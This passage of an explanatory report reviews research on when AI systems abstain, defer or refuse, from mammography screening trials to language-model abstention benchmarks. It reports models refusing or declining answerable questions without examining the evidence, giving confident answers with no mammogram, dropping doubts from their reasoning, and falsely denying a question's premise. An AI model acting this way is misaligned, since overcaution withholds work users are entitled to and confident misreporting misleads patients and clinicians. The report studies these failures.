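Another option is to hide the doubtful parts. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI answers in which some statements were probably false. Some versions highlighted those statements, while others deleted them or made them vaguer, for instance changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the answers more when the statements were deleted or made vaguer than when they were highlighted, and thought the answers were just as good. Some of that trust was deserved, because the edited answers contained fewer errors. But human annotators had identified the false statements. A model doing this without them would miss some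 errors, and readers would trust those too.

### How people respond to refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people were most satisfied with an AI's correct answers, then with its false ones, and least with outright refusals. The 599 participants each rated 18 responses on a five-point scale, and for most of them two or four of the responses were refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they preferred a doubtful answer to no answer.

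When the system refused to answer only twice, adding a reason such as "I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant, so explanations may work only for a system that seldom refuses. The refusals did not significantly change people's overall opinion of the system, except among people who strongly disliked uncertainty, who preferred the system that always answered. These people were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

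Nahar and colleagues expected that refusals might make participants trust the remaining answers more, by suggesting that the system answered only when it was sure. They found no such effect. Participants were right not to trust the answers more, because half of the answers were false in every group, however often the system refused. A system that withheld mainly its wrong answers might still earn more trust over time, which the experiment can't rule out. The experiment also measured satisfaction using general-knowledge questions, where a false answer had no consequences for participants. Clinicians have more at stake when they work with an AI that leaves difficult cases to them.

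The refusals in this experiment included at most a reason, and never a next step. Li and colleagues cite research in which redirection made refusals less frustrating. That is some evidence for adding a next step, though offering to change the subject is much less useful than ordering an HPV test.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice suspended judgement less often, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. So if a model leaves out a doubt, the user's answer may leave it out too.

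## What happens when diagnostic AI can pass a case on?

Some medical AI systems give no answer when their confidence is low and leave the case to a clinician. Researchers call this deferral. Unlike a chatbot's refusal, deferral has a built-in next step in which a person reads the case. Its benefit depends on which cases the system passes on, what the clinician learns about them, and how much the next step burdens the patient. The largest tests are in breast screening.

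### Sorting mammograms in Germany and Sweden

In German screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The PRAIM study added an AI system from Vara to this routine at 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women.

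The system tags the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" before anyone reads them. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judges one of these unsuspicious, an alert marks the worrying area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. All other mammograms get no label. These figures cover the 260,739 women who had at least one radiologist read their mammograms with the AI software.

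| AI label | Share of mammograms | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.4% | 16 seconds |
| None | 39.1% | 30 seconds |
| Safety net | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

The system's coverage was therefore about 61%, though radiologists still read everything. They recalled 1,905 women despite a "normal" tag, and 20 of them (about 1 in 95) had cancer. Among the other women they recalled, about 1 in 6 had cancer. The safety net alert appeared for 2,233 mammograms. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of these, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in this group. They rejected the alert for the other 1,156, and it will take two or three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

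After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. The adjustment matters because PRAIM did not assign women at random, and radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software. Some read the "normal" mammograms with it and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the statistical model. The AI group had the higher cancer detection rate with or without adjustment.

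The Swedish MASAI trial is stronger evidence because it randomised 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the group. The system flagged 655 of the mammograms scored 10 as extra-high risk. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

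The last two rows of this table come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
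|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial also met its main goal, which was to show that interval cancers were not much more common with AI. Their rate was 12% lower, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not show that AI made them less common. The news site ecancer went too far in reporting that AI-supported screening "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

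The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11, but screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Radiologists would probably have found many of the rest of these at the next round, and early treatment may help those women. But some might never have caused harm, and finding them also raises the sensitivity figure. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, than the group screened without AI.

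MASAI's system passes cases on in an unusual sense, since at least one human still reads every woman's mammogram. A score of 10 means that the mammogram looks suspicious, which is different from the AI being unsure about it. The second radiologist reads the mammograms most likely to show cancer, because a second reading can find the most there.

### How much can the AI decide alone?

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal". Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read. In the AI group, 1,905 women would have avoided a recall, but the 20 cancers that radiologists found among them would have been missed. That is about 94 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. Nobody tried this on patients during the study, but Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography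 Vision-Language Models* that Vara has received European certification for a system that lets low-risk mammograms bypass radiologists.

The result depends on the cut-off. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* uses 122,969 past examinations in Norway, which an AI system had scored from 1 to 10, to estimate the effect of different cut-offs.

| Mammograms that two radiologists read | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 |
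|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2% | 6.1 |
| Scores 6 to 10 | 2.6% | 6.0 |
| Score 10 only | 1.2% | 5.3 |

Skipping the lower half of the scores halves the reading and misses about 2% of the cancers. Skipping everything that scores below 10 misses about 13%.

A software update can also make a cut-off outdated. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. A score of 9 is therefore more reassuring from the newer version. Both versions gave the top score to fewer than half of the interval cancers, so the AI often misses cancers that radiologists also miss. A hospital that lets the AI clear mammograms alone should recheck its cut-off after every update. Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM.

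### Separating doubt from suspicion

A suspicion score doesn't measure how sure the AI is of that score. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a design, tested by Sarah Verboom's team in the Netherlands, in which the AI also estimates its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman; otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

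The team tried eight measures of uncertainty (HealthDay, 2025). The best was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region of the image. For a probability *p*, entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100% and peaks at 1 when *p* is 50%. At 2% it is about 0.14, and at 10% about 0.47. The probability is an average because a network can produce several outputs for the same image. In a separate conference paper, Verboom, Kroes and colleagues got these outputs by randomly varying which layers of the network were active. They also tested a second measure of uncertainty, based on how much the outputs differed from one another.

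The team applied the design to 41,469 past examinations, using half of the women to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI would have decided the 38% of examinations it classified with certainty, and radiologists would have read the other 62%. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 instead of 23.9, and the cancer detection rate 6.6 instead of 6.7. In the cases it decided alone, the AI would have missed one cancer that screening had found. It was an early, non-invasive cancer in a 52-year-old woman, and the two radiologists had disagreed about it.

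Cancer was about as common among the certain examinations (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000), so certainty did not mean low risk. But the AI was much better at telling women with cancer from women without it on the certain examinations, where it had a 96% chance of ranking a woman with cancer above one without, compared with 87% on the uncertain ones.

Entropy is an odd measure for this decision, though, because it peaks at a probability of 50%, and radiologists recall women at much lower probabilities of cancer. In PRAIM, fewer than one in five recalled women had cancer. If the AI's score were a true probability of cancer, the cases where recall is a close call would lie well below 50%, and a rule based on entropy would defer some cases in which the right decision was clear. Entropy may work anyway because the scores are not true probabilities. Verboom says such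 networks tend to be overconfident.

Verboom told AuntMinnie that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations that the AI classified as uncertain (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). Deferral therefore gives radiologists a harder mix of cases than they are used to. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain results, so the AI would save the least work on their examinations.

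The design would also leave about 19% of recalls to the AI alone. Verboom says most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could review the AI's recalls as well as its uncertain cases. This would add little work, since recalls are rare. The study used old records, so it can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew the AI had marked a case as uncertain. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the savings may differ in the US, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

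### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Dutch radiologists would take over an uncertain case without the woman noticing, but patients in Thailand had to travel when an AI system passed their case on. Google had developed the system to check photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues described its use in 11 Thai clinics, where nurses took the photographs and the system was supposed to give a result within minutes instead of weeks.

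In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Many of these nondiagnostic results had a simple cause, such as a room that the nurses couldn't make dark enough. The developers had set a strict standard for image quality to avoid wrong answers. But the study's rules sent every patient with a rejected image to an eye specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long trip and a day without pay. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they could see no sign of disease. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study.

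The researchers then changed the rules so that an eye specialist first reviewed each rejected image and the patient's records, and referred the patient only if that seemed necessary. The AI could keep its strict standard because an abstention now burdened the patient much less. A system that abstains on a fifth of images may be acceptable if a specialist can review them the same day, but nearly useless if each abstention means the patient has to travel.

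### How clinicians respond to a deferral

Designers often assume that clinicians who receive a deferred case will do as well as they would without AI. In 2025, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians, who made diagnosis and treatment decisions for hospital patients. Their accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when the AI gave them wrong predictions. When the AI abstained in those cases instead, accuracy was 64%. The estimates are rough, with margins of about ten points each way, but abstention seems to have prevented most of the drop in accuracy.

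It also changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. When they knew that the AI had abstained, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than when they had no AI. They may have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient was well. If so, readers can mistake a bare "no prediction" for a finding, as they could with an "intermediate probability" lung scan.

What the clinician sees alongside a deferral probably matters too. In a 2022 study by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, people reviewing wildlife photographs were more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its guess. The participants were not clinicians reading scans, but *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) cites related evidence from mammography. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, BI-RADS categories that supposedly came from an AI influenced radiologists even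 when the categories were wrong.

MASAI's designers hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and that a high score would make them less likely to overlook a cancer. The radiologists' instructions were to recall women with an extra-high-risk mammogram unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women. This kept false alarms low, and it suggests that experienced readers can use an AI's label without giving up their own judgement.

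### Why the likeliest label can mislead

An AI system's answer can also obscure uncertainty. Humpherys and Jones argue that medical AI should report the patient's risk as well as the most likely category. Their main example is a mammogram that an AI puts in BI-RADS category 3 ("probably benign") with 70% probability and in category 4A (low suspicion) with 30%. They assume that 1% of category 3 findings and 6% of category 4A findings are cancer.

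| Category | Probability | Cases per 1,000 such mammograms | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 700 | 7 |
| 4A | 30% | 300 | 18 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 25 |

The most likely label is "probably benign" (category 3), but the risk of cancer is 2.5%, above that category's 2% limit. With these figures, the risk stays above the limit unless the AI is at least 80% sure of category 3.

The general formula multiplies the probability *q* of each category by the risk *r* within it and adds up the results:

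risk = *q*₁*r*₁ + *q*₂*r*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*r*ₙ

Reporting only the top label discards the probability of the other categories. It also wrongly treats the patient's risk as the same as that of people known to be in the top category, when the AI has only predicted that the patient is in it.

In the second example, an AI tool gives a patient with chest pain a 52% probability of acid reflux and an 18% probability of muscle pain, both nearly harmless. The other 30% is split among a heart attack or a related condition (18%), a clot in the lung (8%) and a tear in the aorta (4%). Humpherys and Jones assume that the chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is 0.1% for reflux and 50% for a torn aorta, with the other two serious causes in between. The patient's overall risk is then 5.6%, more than fifty times the risk for reflux. An insurer whose software received only the word "reflux" might refuse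 to pay for a scan.

These numbers are hypothetical, and the mammogram example is sensitive to them. If 4% of category 4A findings were cancer instead of 6%, the overall risk would be 1.9%, and "probably benign" would fit after all. The formula also works only if the AI's probabilities are correct for the place where doctors use it and each category carries the same risk for every patient in it. The second condition could easily fail, because the category 3 findings an AI is uncertain about may be more likely to be cancer than typical ones. In that case, even 2.5% would underestimate the risk.

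The first condition fails when an AI moves to a hospital with different patients. Suppose category 3 findings outnumbered 4A findings by nine to one where developers built the system, but only by three to two at the new hospital. For the same image, the correct probability of category 3 falls from 70% to 28%, that of 4A rises from 30% to 72%, and the risk rises to 4.6%.

Humpherys and Jones want the AI to report the risk of cancer alongside the label. They do not want it to relabel the mammogram as 4A, because BI-RADS categories describe what a radiologist sees and are not just ranges of probability. The argument is arithmetically sound, and it also applies to deferral. A radiologist who receives an uncertain case with a stated 2.5% risk of cancer has more information than one who receives only "probably benign" or "no prediction". No one has yet tested whether radiologists would make better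 decisions with the number.

A probability can't express every kind of doubt. Chegini and Mahloojifar (2025), in *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information*, converted a model's entropy into BI-RADS categories. Entropy up to 0.14 counted as category 3 if the model leaned towards benign. The researchers couldn't give category 0 an entropy range, because an "incomplete" report carries no likelihood of cancer. Radiologists had put some masses in category 0 because they needed more images, but the model classified these masses as benign or malignant, with 76% accuracy.

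### Confident answers without a mammogram

A system must detect a problem with a case before it can pass the case on. Nam and colleagues tested this in four small open models that take images and text. They asked each model to choose a BI-RADS category or a breast density category for a mammogram, rate its confidence and explain its answer. Then they replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank image, or removed it. The models could always choose "none of the above", which was the correct answer when there was no mammogram.

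This table shows how often they chose it.

| Model | BI-RADS, real mammogram | BI-RADS, no mammogram | Density, real mammogram | Density, no mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 21% | 0% | 21% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63% | 92% | 33% | 82% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14% | 91% | 0% | 75% |

MedGemma and Lingshu, the two models with medical training, usually named a category even when there was no mammogram. In those cases, MedGemma's average confidence in its BI-RADS answers was about 95 out of 100. Qwen abstained far more often, but it also abstained on most real mammograms when asked for a BI-RADS category. It would have scored well on a test that used only blank images. InternVL was the only model that usually answered when it had a mammogram and usually abstained when it didn't.

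The BI-RADS half of the test is a little unfair, because a model would have been marked wrong for answering "incomplete" to a blank image, although a radiologist might say much the same. The density question has no "incomplete" category, and MedGemma and Lingshu still named a density for at least about four in five of the missing mammograms.

These models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters and were already poor at reading mammograms. None did better on BI-RADS than a program that always gave the most common category. Larger models may notice a missing image more reliably, but Nam and colleagues did not test this. The Thai eye system caused trouble, but it did check images against a separate quality standard before giving a result. A general-purpose model has no such check unless a developer adds one.

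## When do language models decline to answer, and for what reasons?

Language models often answer questions they should decline, though some of the latest ones also decline questions they could answer. The broadest test of this is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta. It combines 17 existing datasets, chosen from a shortlist of 82, with three new ones made by taking maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones to test whether a model declines too readily.

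The benchmark covers six situations that call for abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of the dog.

| Situation | Example | Closest professional result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | How much prednisone should my dog get at 5 mg per kg? | Incomplete |
| Unclear intent | What is the population of Springfield? | Incomplete |
| Outdated information | Who won last week's election? | Incomplete |
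| Answer unknown | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? | Indeterminate |
| False premise | Why did Einstein win a Nobel Prize for relativity? | None |
| Subjective question | Is it better to live in a city or a village? | None |

Models' reasons for declining most closely match those behind indeterminate findings in professional reports when context is missing, and the model can ask for the missing fact, such as a dog's weight. When the intent is unclear, the model needs to know what the user means, not more evidence. Outdated information is harder to notice. A radiologist can see that earlier images are missing, but a model whose training ended a year ago has an old answer that looks current.

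A question with no known answer resembles an indeterminate result, since the evidence doesn't settle it. But an indeterminate scan usually leads to another test, and there may be no further test for a question that nobody has answered. A question with a false premise calls for a correction, which is a definite answer. A subjective question has no correct answer that anyone could check later.

None of the six reasons corresponds to a nondiagnostic result, whose nearest equivalent would be a blurred photograph or a garbled file. The list also leaves out the most ordinary reason for declining, a gap in the model's own knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues don't claim it is complete.

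A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each reply as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched human labels for 88% of a sample. The definition of abstention includes caveats, requests for details and partial answers. A model that tells the dog's owner "I don't know" therefore gets the same credit as one that asks for the dog's weight, although only the second reply is much use.

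### More reasoning, less abstention

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models did best on questions with unknown answers, with nearly perfect recall on one set. They struggled with the other five kinds of question, and on one set of medical questions they almost never declined. Size made little difference. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters did about as well on average as one with 8 billion. On questions with outdated answers, the more accurate models tended to decline less.

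Training on example replies and human preferences improved abstention in most situations but made it worse when questions were missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contain few such questions.

Training a model to reason through a problem in writing before it answers can make it worse at abstaining. This is surprising, because reasoning might be expected to help it notice that a problem has no solution. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from. The reasoning versions were 24% worse at abstaining on average, and the decline extended to maths and science, the subjects they had trained on most. They often invented the missing information. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another.

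The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. One likely cause is that this training rewards correct final answers and gives little reward for responding that there isn't one. A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without causing many more needless abstentions, so the models could decline more often than they did by default.

Later studies found the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models from six families tended to abstain worse than their ordinary versions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions based on pages newer than the models' training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 45% of these with its thinking mode off and only 6.7% with it on. The gap was smaller when the model could search a collection of documents, where it declined 87.7%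 with thinking off and 73.7% with it on.

### Do the models of 2026 decline too much?

Tests of the latest models use different questions from AbstentionBench, so the scores can't be compared directly. *EarthRecord* (2026) gave AI agents questions about satellite images of changing land. Twelve of the questions lacked the evidence for an answer, and each model attempted each one three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5.

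But several models also declined to answer questions that had an answer. These counts, calculated from the published percentages, cover 123 attempts at 41 answerable questions that required a map.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82 | 35 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57 | 61 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 85 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 88 | 25 |

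GPT-6 Astra has the lowest selective risk, with one error in 51 answers, but it answered only 41% of the questions. It gave 38 fewer right answers and 24 fewer wrong ones than GPT-6 Sol, so it is the better choice of the two if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. GPT-6.1 Terra is harder to justify, because GPT-6.1 Sol gave far more right answers and one fewer wrong one.

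A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model can tell when an answer is missing. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the right answer with a wrong one and asked again. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. It rose from 63% to 74% for ChatGPT Astra and from 36% to 47% for Claude Fable 5.1. The changes for the other six models could have been due to chance.

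Wilcox and colleagues call it a "false abstention" when a model declines even though the right answer is among the options. That label is harsh, since a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to decline. Going by the published scores, when the right answer was listed and ChatGPT Astra chose to answer, it was right about 92% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost never declined, was right about 58% of the time. No expert checked the questions, so some may be faulty.

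Claude Opus 5.5 was more selective in a test of scientific data analysis, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026). It never chose the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" when it had the original data, but chose it in 59% of runs after the researchers removed the data. Some of the other answers it gave without the data may have been reasonable, because agents could solve some questions by elimination.

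### Medical questions with a missing detail

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical exam questions in four versions: the original, the original with an option to abstain, and both of these again after a language model had removed details that the answer depended on. A careful doctor would treat a case without those details as incomplete and ask for them.

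The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a list of plausible answers. A longer list means the model is less certain. They used 30% of the questions to find a cut-off at which the list should include the right answer at least 90% of the time, then applied it to the rest. If the cut-off is 20% and a model gives the four options probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the list contains the first two.

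Adding the option to abstain lengthened the lists of candidate answers much more than removing the vital details did. This may be partly an artefact, because the option is itself another candidate. Even so, losing essential information should have made the models far less certain. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and accurate models often failed to abstain.

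Human annotators then reviewed some of the questions with missing details and judged that abstaining was right for 77.55% of them. The model abstained on only 13.16% of those, and 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. These percentages match 38 of 49, 5 of 38 and 5 of 7, so the sample may have been very small. The results support the finding that the model rarely abstained when it should have, but they are weak evidence of how often its abstentions were justified.

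### Models that ignore the price of an error

Under Chow's rule, a model should decline more often when the penalty for a mistake is larger. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using a method called RiskEval. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and set a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. Under the rule, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident when the penalty is 10 points, and more than 99% confident when the penalty is 100.

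The models almost always answered, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Telling them to base the decision on their own confidence made hardly any difference. On a very hard set of expert questions, all ten models scored below zero on average when the penalty was 10 or more, so each would have done better by declining every question. GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 51%, but only 19% of its decisions to answer or decline matched the confidence-based rule.

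Wang and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a simple program applied the rule to each model's stated confidence. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost 0. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose only from −0.52 to −0.17, because its average confidence of 89% was far above its accuracy. The program can correct a model's decisions, but it depends on the model's confidence being roughly right.

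RiskEval tested models from before the GPT-6 generation. GPT-6 Astra declines much more often, but the tests of it described above did not vary the penalty for an error, so they can't show whether it adjusts to the stakes or is more cautious everywhere.

### Directions that make a model decline

Why a model declines matters as well as how often. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of training data, therefore tests uncertainty and safety separately. Son and colleagues had found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety overlap heavily inside a model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa added unclear questions to the comparison in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (November 2026).

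They wrote 64 pairs of prompts for each reason, using the same template for both prompts in a pair. For ambiguity, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has more than one answer, but adding "2006" before "film" leaves only one. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, and for safety, they replaced a harmful action with a harmless one. They ran the pairs through Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and calculated an "abstention direction" for each reason, much as Son and colleagues calculated refusal directions.

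They then changed the model's activations while it was answering new questions:

*x*′ = *x* + *m r*

Here *x* is the activations at one layer, *r* is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and *m* is the strength of the change. In the middle layers, a negative *m* made the model decline less often for all three reasons, and a positive *m* made it decline more often, except on harmful requests, which it already refused every time. Random directions had no clear effect. In one case, the model had confidently given a wrong date for a bill about the US Pledge of Allegiance. Adding the direction for unclear questions made it ask which bill the user meant.

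Changing the direction for unclear questions also changed how often the model declined when it lacked knowledge, but did not affect safety refusals. Changing the direction for either missing knowledge or safety affected all three kinds of abstention.

The cosine similarities between the most effective directions were only 0.09 to 0.19, although unrelated directions would be within about 0.02 of zero. Son and colleagues found much higher similarities of 0.70 to 0.79, but with different prompts and models. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, so nobody knows yet which range is more typical of large models.

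### Can a stated reason be trusted?

Like Son and colleagues' results, the separate directions suggest that a model has some basis for telling the user which reason applies. But because the directions overlap, a change aimed at one kind of refusal can alter another. When Itai and colleagues weakened the safety direction, the model stopped responding that it didn't recall a fictional film character and instead named an invented actress who had supposedly played her. A developer trying to reduce unnecessary safety refusals could therefore cause the model to make up more facts.

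Some reasons for declining also seem to have a firmer basis in the model's activations than others. In the middle layers, the activations clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones and, less strongly, invented names from real ones. They did not separate clear questions from unclear ones to a comparable degree. The model may therefore be least reliable at recognising ambiguous questions, although the prompts in those pairs also differed by the fewest words, which could explain the weaker separation.

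Itai and colleagues recorded whether the model declined but did not systematically check its explanations. Other tests suggest that explanations can be wrong. When models in *DeclineCraft* had no documents to search, 32.4% of their replies to the unanswerable questions denied the question's premise, even though newer pages contained an answer. The models could truthfully have replied, "I have no information about that." A user who is told that the premise is false may stop looking for the answer.

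In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models usually gave up on recognition questions after two or three steps, mostly without viewing an image, like a radiologist reporting "incomplete" without opening the images. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly every time, so the evidence for those 12 was sufficient and GPT-6 Astra had not examined it properly.

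Users can check some of the reasons a model gives for declining. If the stated reason is that the dog's weight is missing, the owner can supply it and see whether the model answers. Users have a much harder time checking whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer or whether an answer would be dangerous.

### From flat refusals to partial answers

OpenAI used to train its models to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could fail in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They used two differently worded prompts to ask o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. It answered one in full and refused outright when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

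For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe completions", a training method that judges the reply instead of the request. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and a safer alternative. During training, each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the two are multiplied:

reward = helpfulness × safety

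A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An equally safe general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6, so the model gets the highest reward by helping as much as it safely can.

OpenAI compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points higher when it was malicious. GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

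GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of another model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completions made this model safer when intent was unclear and left its safety about the same otherwise. Its helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale, partly because a flat refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale.

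The human reviews are more convincing because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's safety policy. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. They rated 90% of the new version's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the old one's. Other researchers are working on similar methods, such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), which keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

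GPT-5's reply to the firework question has two of the three parts of a good professional category. It gives a reason for withholding the figures and suggests next steps, such as consulting the manufacturer's data. It also discloses that something is missing. Without that disclosure, a partial answer could pass for a complete one, like a genetic report that omits VUS-low variants without saying so.

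### What developers ask of an uncertain model

The rules in an early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also include expressing uncertainty, stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions where appropriate, according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Clarifying questions are the right response to two of AbstentionBench's situations, missing context and unclear intent. An August 2026 update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is a third AbstentionBench situation, and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

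Models may not follow these rules in practice. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document a "north star" and present tests of how closely models follow it.

The rules on uncertainty also rank low. In the early 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions were only "guidelines", while the rules against lying and factual errors ranked higher. The *Model Spec* (2025) states that customisation should never override anything above the guideline level, which implies that it may override guidelines. If the ranking still holds, a company could set up an assistant that rarely admits doubt, as long as it doesn't lie.

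## Can language models be trained to report graded uncertainty honestly?

Language models can be trained to report graded uncertainty honestly to a degree. Researchers have trained small models to decline questions they would probably get wrong and to state confidence levels that roughly match their accuracy. However, the stated confidence is much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. The training also rewards a model for agreeing with an answer key, which is not quite the same as reporting its own uncertainty honestly.

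### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces false answers to training and testing. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out a date it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will make up at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the same name adds that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

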